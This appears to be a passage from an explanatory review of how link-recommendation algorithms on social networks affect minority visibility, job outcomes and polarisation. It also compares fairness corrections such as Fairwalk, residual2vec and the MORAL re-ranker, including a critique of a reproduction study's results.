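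In Stoica (2023), in *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks*, the result takes the form of an inequality. The share of a group's accounts that have k connections falls roughly as k^(−β), so a larger β means fewer popular accounts. If both groups have the same homophily,

β(minority, with recommendations) > β(minority) > 3 > β(majority) > β(majority, with recommendations)

Suppose the two middle exponents are 3.2 and 2.8, and recommendations move them to 3.4 and 2.6. Without recommendations, the majority's advantage is about six times as large among accounts with at least 1,000 connections as among those with at least ten. With recommendations, it is about 40 times as large.

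The effect can reverse if the minority has much stronger homophily than the majority. In the model, it also requires some initial homophily. Stoica told NYU Journalism that the algorithms had amplified the glass ceiling without creating it. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, also found that group size and homophily affect how many members of a minority rank among the best-connected nodes, even without a recommender.

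The Instagram figures show what the algorithms would have suggested, but no user received those suggestions. The Twitter data show what happened after users could accept suggestions.

### Minorities after thirty rounds of suggestions

In *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022) studied rankings on artificial networks that combine homophily with a preference for popular nodes. Rankings that concentrated importance on a few nodes also tended to represent the groups less fairly. The researchers ranked each network once, so their results don't cover repeated rounds.

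In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) simulated the loop on the same kind of network. Each network had 1,000 nodes with directed links, and in the main experiments 30% of nodes belonged to a minority. They varied each group's homophily from 0 to 1. At 0.5, a node has no preference for either group, and at 0.8 it is four times as likely to link to a member of its own group as to an equally popular outsider.

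In every round, each node accepted its top suggestion and dropped one of its links at random. After 30 rounds, Ferrara and colleagues measured the minority's visibility, its share of the 10% of nodes with the highest PageRank. They compared five recommenders:

- personalised PageRank
- Twitter's Who to Follow algorithm
- a count of two-step paths
- a count of accounts that both users follow
- node2vec, which recommends the node with the most similar vector

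All five closed triangles and made the networks more clustered. All except node2vec made follower counts more unequal.

The effect on the minority depended on the starting network. When both groups preferred outsiders, the first three recommenders reduced the minority's visibility. They also reduced it when both groups had a homophily of 0.8, because they added links to the majority. But when the minority started with a homophily of 0.9 and the majority with 0.7, these recommenders added links within the minority, which could make it more visible. Overall, four of the five recommenders reduced the minority's visibility more often than the majority's.

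Node2vec spread links more evenly between popular and unpopular nodes. But when both groups had strong homophily, it increased the share of links within each group. Embeddings may therefore not make recommendations as diverse as hoped, since a method can reduce the advantage of hubs and still separate social groups.

Two of the simulation's assumptions probably affect how fast the changes happen. First, a node that starts with 30 links, the average in these networks, keeps only about 37% of them after 30 rounds, and recommendations supply the rest. On Twitter, the rise after the launch was less than a fifth of all new follows. Second, Ferrara and colleagues let every node accept its top suggestion, because earlier simulations had found that the acceptance rule made little difference. But Twitter users accepted suggestions of popular accounts far more often than suggestions of other accounts,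 which could make follower counts even more unequal.

Other simulations broadly agree about the direction of the effect. Horta Ribeiro (2022), in *Effects of social recommendation*, summarises a model by Fabbri and colleagues in which repeated recommendations made popular users more popular and gave minorities with strong homophily unequal exposure. Ferrara and colleagues report that, in this model, the minority's homophily affected how quickly the inequality grew, while the minority's relative size affected how large it became. Horta Ribeiro notes a lack of field evidence on the size of such effects, perhaps because they are hard to separate from the inequality that arises as a network grows on its own.

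The long-term effect can be the opposite of the short-term one. In the simulations of *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions could reduce degree inequality at first but make it substantially worse later. The effects could also last after the suggestions stopped, partly because the added links had changed how people formed new ones. With this indirect influence removed, the network moved faster towards the state it would have reached naturally. The same influence is the difference between the two columns of hub shares in the monthly example.

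The early drop in inequality conflicts with the Twitter data, where popular accounts gained most within four weeks. The difference may come from how the networks grow without suggestions. Friend-of-friend methods suggest accounts roughly in proportion to their follower counts. This widens the gap between popular and less popular accounts if popular accounts would otherwise grow less than proportionally, as they did on Twitter, and narrows it if they would otherwise grow more than proportionally.

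### Mutual contacts and new jobs

Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn tested how the choice of suggestions affects people's careers by randomly varying its "People You May Know" algorithm for over 20 million members. These members formed about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. The versions of the algorithm differed in how many weak ties they led members to add, meaning connections to people with whom they had relatively few contacts in common.

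The researchers measured the strength of a tie between members x and y with a version of the Jaccard coefficient that leaves out x and y themselves:

strength = mutual connections / (k(x) + k(y) − mutual connections − 2)

The researchers counted a job as having passed through a connection if one member joined a company at least a year after the other had worked there, and the two had already been connected for at least a year. A simple correlation suggested that stronger ties led to more jobs. However, people who are looking for work may add different kinds of contacts, so the researchers used only the differences in new ties that the random assignment caused.

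This changed the result, and the chance of getting a job now rose with the number of mutual connections up to about ten, then fell. When tie strength was measured instead by how often two members messaged each other, the weakest ties were the most useful.

For well-connected members, the top pairs in a common-neighbours ranking may have far more than ten mutual contacts. A predictor can therefore be accurate about who will connect and still suggest people who are less useful for finding work. But the experiments don't support suggesting complete strangers, because having some mutual contacts helped.

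The benefits also varied by industry. In 2019, weak ties led to more job applications in industries that rely heavily on software, while strong ties led to more in industries that use less of it. Members still chose which suggestions to accept, and those who saw the altered suggestions were somewhat younger and more active in looking for work than others, so the results apply most directly to people who use such suggestions. Benefits other than jobs, such as emotional support, may depend on tie strength differently.

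### Filter bubbles and people's own choices

Sinha and colleagues connected systematic bias to filter bubbles, in which recommendations surround people with contacts and views like those they already have, but their experiment did not test for one. A filter bubble forms only if users accept the over-produced suggestions, the new edges are more closed than the ones people would have formed anyway, and this narrows what people see or think.

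The Twitter data give some evidence that follow suggestions increased triangle closure somewhat, though most of it came from people's own choices, or at least from influences other than the suggestions. Before the launch, 72% of new follows closed at least one triangle. Afterwards, 75% did, and the median number of triangles that a new follow closed rose from five to seven.

Bias towards hubs may counteract bias towards one's own community. In the Twitter experiment by Sanz-Cruzado and Castells, suggesting the most popular accounts to everyone roughly doubled a measure of edges between communities. People who follow the same celebrities may have more in common, even though attention becomes more concentrated. Su and colleagues cite research in which recommendations gave users more in common by increasing consumption and pushing them towards similar products. A predictor that favours both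 hubs and nearby nodes, as the heuristics in the 2018 experiment did, could narrow people's networks in one respect and broaden them in another.

Researchers often use simulations to study the separate question of whether a closed network makes opinions more extreme. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) starts from a model in which random pairs of people meet and their opinions move closer if they already differ by less than a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, for example, people with opinions of 0.4 and 0.5 move closer together, while people with opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 stay where they are. The paper then adds an algorithm that favours meetings between like-minded people, and the population splits into more groups. People in the model can't decline a suggestion, so the results can't separate the effect of the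 algorithm from the effect of users' choices.

*Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, a 2026 review, describes work by Mäs and Bischofberger in which the effect of personalisation on polarisation depended largely on how people were assumed to influence each other's opinions. *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation* found that filtering might worsen polarisation, but that the structure of people's ties was a key factor. Link suggestions could therefore matter, since they make networks more clustered, and the review reports that clustering generally makes echo chambers more likely. However, most of these simulations model which posts or opinions people see. The review singles out one by Cinus and colleagues for modelling suggestions of new contacts, which can strengthen echo chambers.

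The evidence outside simulations is also mixed. *Consensus or conflict*, a 2026 review of research on recommender systems and polarisation, found no consistent relationship between the two. Results varied with the method, platform and outcome studied. There was more evidence that people saw a narrower range of views than that their own views became more extreme.

Bessi, Zollo and colleagues (2016), in *Users Polarization on Facebook and Youtube*, compared how 12 million users responded to the same videos on the two platforms. Echo chambers formed on both, and the researchers concluded that the content drove them. The similarity between platforms may be evidence against a particular algorithm being responsible, but both platforms promote content that matches users' preferences, so the comparison can't show what would happen without recommendations.

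*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* gives more direct evidence that an algorithm can narrow what people see. For 51 far-left participants, Twitter's ranking amplified posts from far-left accounts they followed by about 22% (95% confidence interval 5% to 43%). It also seemed to reduce posts from right-leaning accounts by 11%, but that estimate could easily be due to chance. The audit covered only posts from accounts the participants already followed, so the ranking's effect was in addition to the effect of their own choices about whom to follow. A platform can therefore narrow what people see even if its contact suggestions are unbiased.

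## Methods that correct the bias, and their cost

A platform whose model predicts too many edges of one type can change the training data, the training process, the scores or the final ranking. Changing the data or the training affects everything the model learns but gives little control over the mix of edge types at the top of the list. Reranking sets that mix almost exactly, though it can't improve the predictions themselves.

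### Steering the random walks

Rahman, Surma and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwalk*, changed how the walks in node2vec choose their next step:

1. Sort the current node's neighbours by their sensitive attribute.
2. Pick one of the groups present, each with the same probability.
3. Pick a neighbour at random from that group.

If a man has nine male friends and one female friend, an ordinary random walk moves from him to the woman 10% of the time, while Fairwalk does so 50% of the time. The rest of the training stays the same.

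Suppose the two communities of the seven-node graph are social groups. Fairwalk then changes the walk only at H, where the chance of crossing to D rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The walk stays the same elsewhere because D already has one neighbour in each group and the other five nodes have neighbours only in their own group. The change at H raises the long-run share of visits to the smaller group {D, E, F} from 36% to 58%, although it has only three of the seven nodes.

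Rahman and colleagues tested Fairwalk on Instagram users in London (53,902) and Los Angeles (82,607), with an edge between two people who followed each other. They used software to guess gender and race from profile pictures, so some labels will be wrong. They calculated the share of possible pairs that the system recommended for each type of pair, such as woman–man, and measured bias as the variance of these shares. Compared with node2vec, Fairwalk reduced the variance by 61% for gender and 68% for race in Los Angeles, and by 91% and 61% in London. These are reductions of 38% to 70% in standard deviation.

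The node2vec recommendations that Fairwalk corrected were about as unequal across groups as users' existing friendships. Rahman and colleagues measured how far each group's average share of a user's recommendations was from an equal share. For node2vec, this distance was within 0.015 of the distance in existing friendships in all six comparisons. Fairwalk therefore moves the mix of recommendations away from that of the current network and towards recommending each group equally.

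Rahman and colleagues report that Fairwalk preserves accuracy. Oldenburg and colleagues measured its precision@1,000 at 0.92 on a Facebook network and 0.53 on a network of basketball players, compared with 0.97 and 0.75 for graph convolutional networks (GCNs). The GCNs also used information about the people, while Fairwalk used only their links and the sensitive attribute, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer.

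### Subtracting what a random network would give

residual2vec, the method of Kojaku and colleagues, removes a bias by comparing the real network with a randomised one that has the same bias. The score of a pair is

score of x and y = ln(chance that a walk from x reaches y / the same chance in the random network)

If the random network keeps every node's degree, the score leaves out the advantage of hubs. If it also keeps the number of edges within and between groups, the score leaves out the preference for edges within groups. In that case, the second probability is y's share of all the edge ends in its group, multiplied by the average probability, over the steps in the window, that a random walk from x's group is in y's group.

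Suppose a network has two groups of equal total degree. Nodes x and y are in one group and z is in the other, and y and z each have 1% of the edge ends in their own group. Walks in the random network stay in their starting group 80% of the time. Real walks from x reach y 0.8% of the time and z 0.6% of the time.

| What the random network keeps | Expected visits to y | Expected visits to z | Score of y | Score of z |
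|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Degrees and groups | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0 | 1.10 |

With the second baseline, z ranks above y because walks reach z three times as often as expected from the groups alone, even though they reach y more often. The method then sets negative scores to zero to reduce computation and compresses the table of scores into short vectors.

Kojaku and colleagues hid half the edges of six networks, and residual2vec had the best or nearly the best AUROC on all of them. However, their predictor didn't use the debiased vectors alone. It added the logarithm of each node's baseline probability back to the dot product:

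final score = dot product + ln(k(x)/2m) + ln(k(y)/2m)

Apart from a constant, the two added terms sum to the logarithm of the preferential attachment score. A pair of nodes with 100 edges each and a dot product of 0 scores 9.2 before the constant, while a pair with four edges each and a dot product of 1.1 scores only 3.9. Kojaku and colleagues report that the added terms improved accuracy substantially and were strong predictors by themselves. Their test used random non-edges, however, and *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* showed that such tests favour methods that score pairs by degree. The results support learning affinity and popularity separately, but do not show that a ranking without degree predicts well.

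Kojaku and colleagues tested the group baseline on a citation network of 242,789 nodes, each representing one journal in one year. They grouped the nodes by year, which made the similarity of two nodes' vectors depend less on their years. The vectors were also among the best at predicting a journal's subject and impact factor, though no method was best at both. They did not test the baseline on social groups.

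### Changing the training

A common approach trains a second model to predict the sensitive attribute from the node vectors, and penalises the main model when those predictions are accurate. Completely random vectors would also avoid this penalty. *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* (2021) argues that hiding the attribute is necessary but not sufficient for unbiased vectors, and that it usually makes them less useful.

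Mattos and colleagues describe a further limit of graph neural networks. On the seven-node graph, A and B have equivalent positions, so a GCN gives them the same vector if their features are the same. The pairs C–A and C–B then always get the same score, even if A is a man and B is a woman, and no penalty during training can make the scores differ.

Training a separate predictor for each type of pair avoids this problem. Sinha and colleagues suggested separate classifiers for near and far pairs, and *Revisiting Link Prediction* improved accuracy by splitting a model into separate networks for structure and features. Mattos and colleagues train one predictor for each combination of social groups. However, a predictor for a rare type has few examples to learn from. In the borrower network, fewer than 2,000 of about 96,000 edges join two members of the smaller age group. The scores of separately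 trained models may also be on different scales, so merging their lists by score can create a new bias.

Another option is to add cross-group edges to the training data, or to count the existing ones several times. Suppose 20% of same-group pairs and 5% of cross-group pairs are edges. Counting each cross-group edge four times multiplies the odds for cross-group pairs by four, which raises the model's estimate for them to about 17%. Counting each edge five times raises it to about 21%. If the pairs within each type were all alike, the top of the list would switch from entirely same-group to entirely cross-group between four and five copies. Real pairs vary, so the change would be more gradual, but a developer would still have to find the right number of copies by trial.

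Subramonian and colleagues add a penalty for their within-group fairness gap, the difference in mean score between pairs with a member of one subgroup and pairs with a member of the other:

training loss = prediction loss + λ · (average gap over the groups)

The developer chooses λ, and a larger value puts more weight on closing the gap. The table shows the gap in mean predicted probability, in percentage points, and the AUROC on the three networks used to test the penalty with a standard GCN.

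| λ | Basketball players: gap | AUROC | Bank clients: gap | AUROC | Computer science papers: gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.752 | 4.5 | 0.912 | 14.5 | 0.778 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.752 | 3.8 | 0.897 | 11.0 | 0.770 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.752 | 2.8 | 0.889 | 9.5 | 0.756 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.753 | 1.2 | 0.876 | 7.2 | 0.741 |

On the papers network (DBLP-Fairness), halving the gap lowered AUROC by 0.037. On the basketball network (NBA), the gap was small to begin with and disappeared with no loss of AUROC. But with the version of the GCN that takes a plain average over neighbours, the penalty widened the gap for bank clients from 1.5 points to between 1.9 and 3.1 points, and AUROC fell from 0.883 to as low as 0.830.

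The gap can shrink without changing the recommendations. If a model moves its predictions for two kinds of pair from 80% and 60% to 55% and 52%, the gap falls from 20 points to 3, but the order of the pairs, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. The prediction loss discourages this because it rewards confident predictions that are correct. Still, the basketball result is consistent with such a compression, and only a count of who appears in the top places would rule it out.

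### Rescaling the scores

Subramonian and colleagues also propose a correction for models that a developer can't retrain. Their theory says that the score of a pair in the same group grows with √(k̂(x)k̂(y)), where k̂ is a node's degree within its group. They suggest dividing the score by a power of this quantity:

new score = score / (√(k̂(x)k̂(y)))^α, with α between 0 and 1

They did not test it. The table applies it to the earlier example, where the original score is a tenth of the square root.

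| Within-group degrees | Original score | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 100 and 4 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 100 and 100 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The hub pair's advantage falls from 25 times to 5 times with α = 0.5, and to 1.4 times with α = 0.9. A developer could choose the α that makes hub pairs' share of the top predictions closest to their share of real new edges.

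This method works poorly with negative scores, which GCNs give to some pairs in the same group. If a model scores a pair of hubs at −2 and a pair of nodes with four edges each at −1, setting α = 0.5 changes the scores to −0.2 and −0.5, so the hub pair moves ahead. Subtracting a popularity term avoids this problem. The knowledge-graph model of Paliwal and colleagues allows this correction because it learns popularity as a separate number for each entity.

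### Building the list one place at a time

MORAL, the method of Mattos and colleagues, combines the separate predictors with a re-ranking step. With two social groups it works as follows.

1. Train three predictors, one on edges within group A, one on edges within group B and one on edges between the groups.
2. Sort the candidate pairs of each type by the score from their own predictor.
3. Choose a target mix. Mattos and colleagues use the mix of the existing edges.
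4. For each place in the final list, work out what the mix so far would become if the next pair were of each type. Pick the type that brings the mix closest to the target, as measured by KL divergence.
5. Put the best remaining pair of that type in the place, and repeat.

Suppose the target is 50% A pairs, 30% B pairs and 20% cross-group pairs (X). The table gives the KL divergence that each choice would produce in the first four places.

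| Place | If A | If B | If X | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.61 | A |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.46 | B |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.07 | X |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.24 | A |

After ten places, the list is A B X A B A A X B A. This is the well-mixed example from the discussion of NDKL, which measures how far a ranking's mix departs from a target.

MORAL doesn't use the scores to choose the type. The target determines the order of the types, unless the method runs out of pairs of one type. MORAL would get the same NDKL if its predictors ranked the pairs within each type at random. For the same reason, its NDKL was the same to four decimal places in three training runs by Oldenburg and colleagues. A low NDKL shows that the re-ranking step works, but it doesn't measure how good the predictors are.

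DetConstSort, an older re-ranking method from LinkedIn's work on candidate search, gives the scores more influence. It enforces the target proportions at each point in the list and otherwise favours the highest-scoring pairs. With a 20% target for cross-group pairs, for example, it might require one in the first five places and two in the first ten, with their exact positions depending on the scores.

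Mattos and colleagues prioritised the mix over accuracy. They note that a similar method could instead optimise a weighted sum of the two. If the weight were the same throughout the list, the target mix would have much less influence farther down, because adding one pair at place k changes the shares by only about 1/k.

### What the reproduction changed

In the original experiments on six networks, MORAL had an NDKL between 0.01 and 0.04 and a precision@1,000 between 0.80 and 1.00. DetConstSort's precision was 0.00 on two networks and 0.07 or less on two more, although it is designed to favour high-scoring pairs.

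Oldenburg and colleagues found errors in the released code besides the wrong target mix. MORAL's re-ranking step compared raw counts with the target shares, so it minimised the wrong divergence. The code for NDKL and splitting the data was missing. They wrote a corrected version and gave MORAL and DetConstSort the same three predictors.

| Network | DetConstSort precision, original | DetConstSort precision, rerun | MORAL precision, rerun | DetConstSort NDKL, rerun | MORAL NDKL, rerun |
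|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers (Credit) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Facebook | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Bank clients (German) | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Basketball players (NBA) | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pokec, sample n | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Pokec, sample z | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

MORAL and DetConstSort now tie on precision on every network. MORAL's lead on NDKL is now 0.02 or less, compared with 0.01 to 0.19 in the original results. MORAL has a clearer lead on attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), which compares each type's share of attention with its target. It scores between 0.001 and 0.003, while DetConstSort scores between 0.011 and 0.123 (lower is better).

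MORAL also wasn't the most accurate method on every network. FairAdj, which Li and colleagues designed for dyadic parity, adjusts the weights of the edges that the neural network uses. On the network of bank clients, it matched MORAL's NDKL and had a precision of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for MORAL. But it ran out of memory on the three largest networks.

To isolate the effect of re-ranking, Oldenburg and colleagues also merged the three predictors' lists by score alone. Averaged over the six networks and two others, re-ranking cut NDKL by 66.9%, from 0.0197 to 0.0065, and AWRF by 92.6%.

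These percentages make the improvement sound larger than it was. The test samples had the target mix, so randomly shuffling a sample with a 50:30:20 mix would give an expected NDKL of about 0.02 over the first 1,000 pairs. The merged lists were already at about that level before re-ranking, so most of what re-ranking removed was chance variation.

### Why precision barely fell

Each time a re-ranker replaces a pair with one of another type, the expected number of correct predictions falls by the difference between the two pairs' probabilities. In the near/far example, restoring the true mix cut expected precision from 30% to 18%. MORAL's precision was still high because replacements reduced it very little in its tests.

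The test samples probably contained about as many non-edges as edges. Random guessing gives an average precision of about 0.5 on a balanced sample, and in the original paper, FairAdj and EDITS, a method that modifies the data before training, scored between 0.50 and 0.53 on the bank clients and the basketball players. If a tenth of the borrower network's edges were in the test, the sample had about 9,600 edges and as many non-edges, and a method needed only 1,000 correct, confident predictions. A good predictor can find several hundred near-certain edges of each common type, so it can replace one with another without losing accuracy.

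Precision can be far lower on the full network than on a balanced sample. A precision that rounds to 1.00 allows up to five errors in the first 1,000 places, or about 0.05% of the 9,600 non-edges in the test. If the same share of the borrower network's roughly 450 million unconnected pairs scored as high, there would be about 234,000 errors alongside some 1,000 correct predictions. Actual performance may be much better, since the test gives only an upper limit on the error rate. But precision on a balanced sample can't show how much a platform would lose by re-ranking its real candidates.

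Results on the basketball network hint that re-ranking may lower precision. The network has only 7,434 edges, so the first 1,000 places take up much of the test sample. In the original results, MORAL's precision there was 0.80, against 0.86 for FairLP, which rebalances the training network, though FairLP's NDKL was much higher (0.20 against 0.02). The two methods also trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of re-ranking, and the before-and-after test of re-ranking didn't include precision.

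### Re-ranking under different levels of homophily

Oldenburg and colleagues also tested MORAL on artificial networks of 1,000 nodes that combined homophily with a preference for popular nodes. They varied the homophily of the majority and of the minority separately, from 0 to 1, and the minority's share of the nodes from 5% to 50%. The node features were random numbers with no information about the groups.

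NDKL and AWRF were highest when about 60% of edges joined members of the same group, whatever the size of the minority. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that such networks leave the most room for imbalances, and recommend starting audits with them.

A simpler explanation is that MORAL's NDKL depends almost entirely on the target mix. The first few places in the list add some unavoidable NDKL, and this part is largest when the types of pair are equally common. With three equal types, 67% of edges lie within a group. If the minority has almost no internal edges, only two types matter, and they are equally common when 50% of edges lie within a group. A peak near 60% falls between these values and would appear even if the predictors had no bias.

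Precision tended to fall as homophily rose, probably because some types of pair became too rare to train on. Precision was also much lower than on real networks, where the node features are informative.

### What each method needs, and what it leaves

| Method | What it needs to know | Bias that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwalk | Everyone's group during training | Towards hubs, and among people whose contacts are all in one group |
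| residual2vec | Degrees, and groups if it is to remove group bias | Towards anything the random network doesn't reproduce, and towards hubs if the score adds degree back |
| Extra cross-group edges | The groups of the people in the training edges | Towards hubs, and towards either type if the number of copies is wrong |
| Within-group penalty | Groups and subgroups during training | Between groups, and at the top of the ranking |
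| Score rescaling | Degrees within each group, and the model's raw scores | Towards nearby nodes and one's own group |
| MORAL or DetConstSort | The type of every candidate pair, and a target mix | Towards any property that isn't part of the type |

The last row matters most for GCNs. If each of MORAL's predictors is a GCN that favours well-connected nodes, the final list can have the right balance of men and women, but most of its places can still go to the hubs of both groups.

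Including hub status in the type would deal with this, and the method also works with types other than social groups. Oldenburg and colleagues tested it on two additional networks. On one, which links 7,698 airports divided into a well-connected core and the rest, MORAL reached a precision of 0.96 and cut NDKL from 0.022 to 0.005. But the number of pair types grows quickly. Adding hub status to two genders raises it from three to ten, and each type needs its own predictor and enough edges to train it.

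Re-ranking also enforces whatever target the developer sets, even a wrong one. To correct systematic bias as Sinha and colleagues define it, the developer should set the target to the mix of edges that will form next, but has to estimate that mix from the most recent edges.
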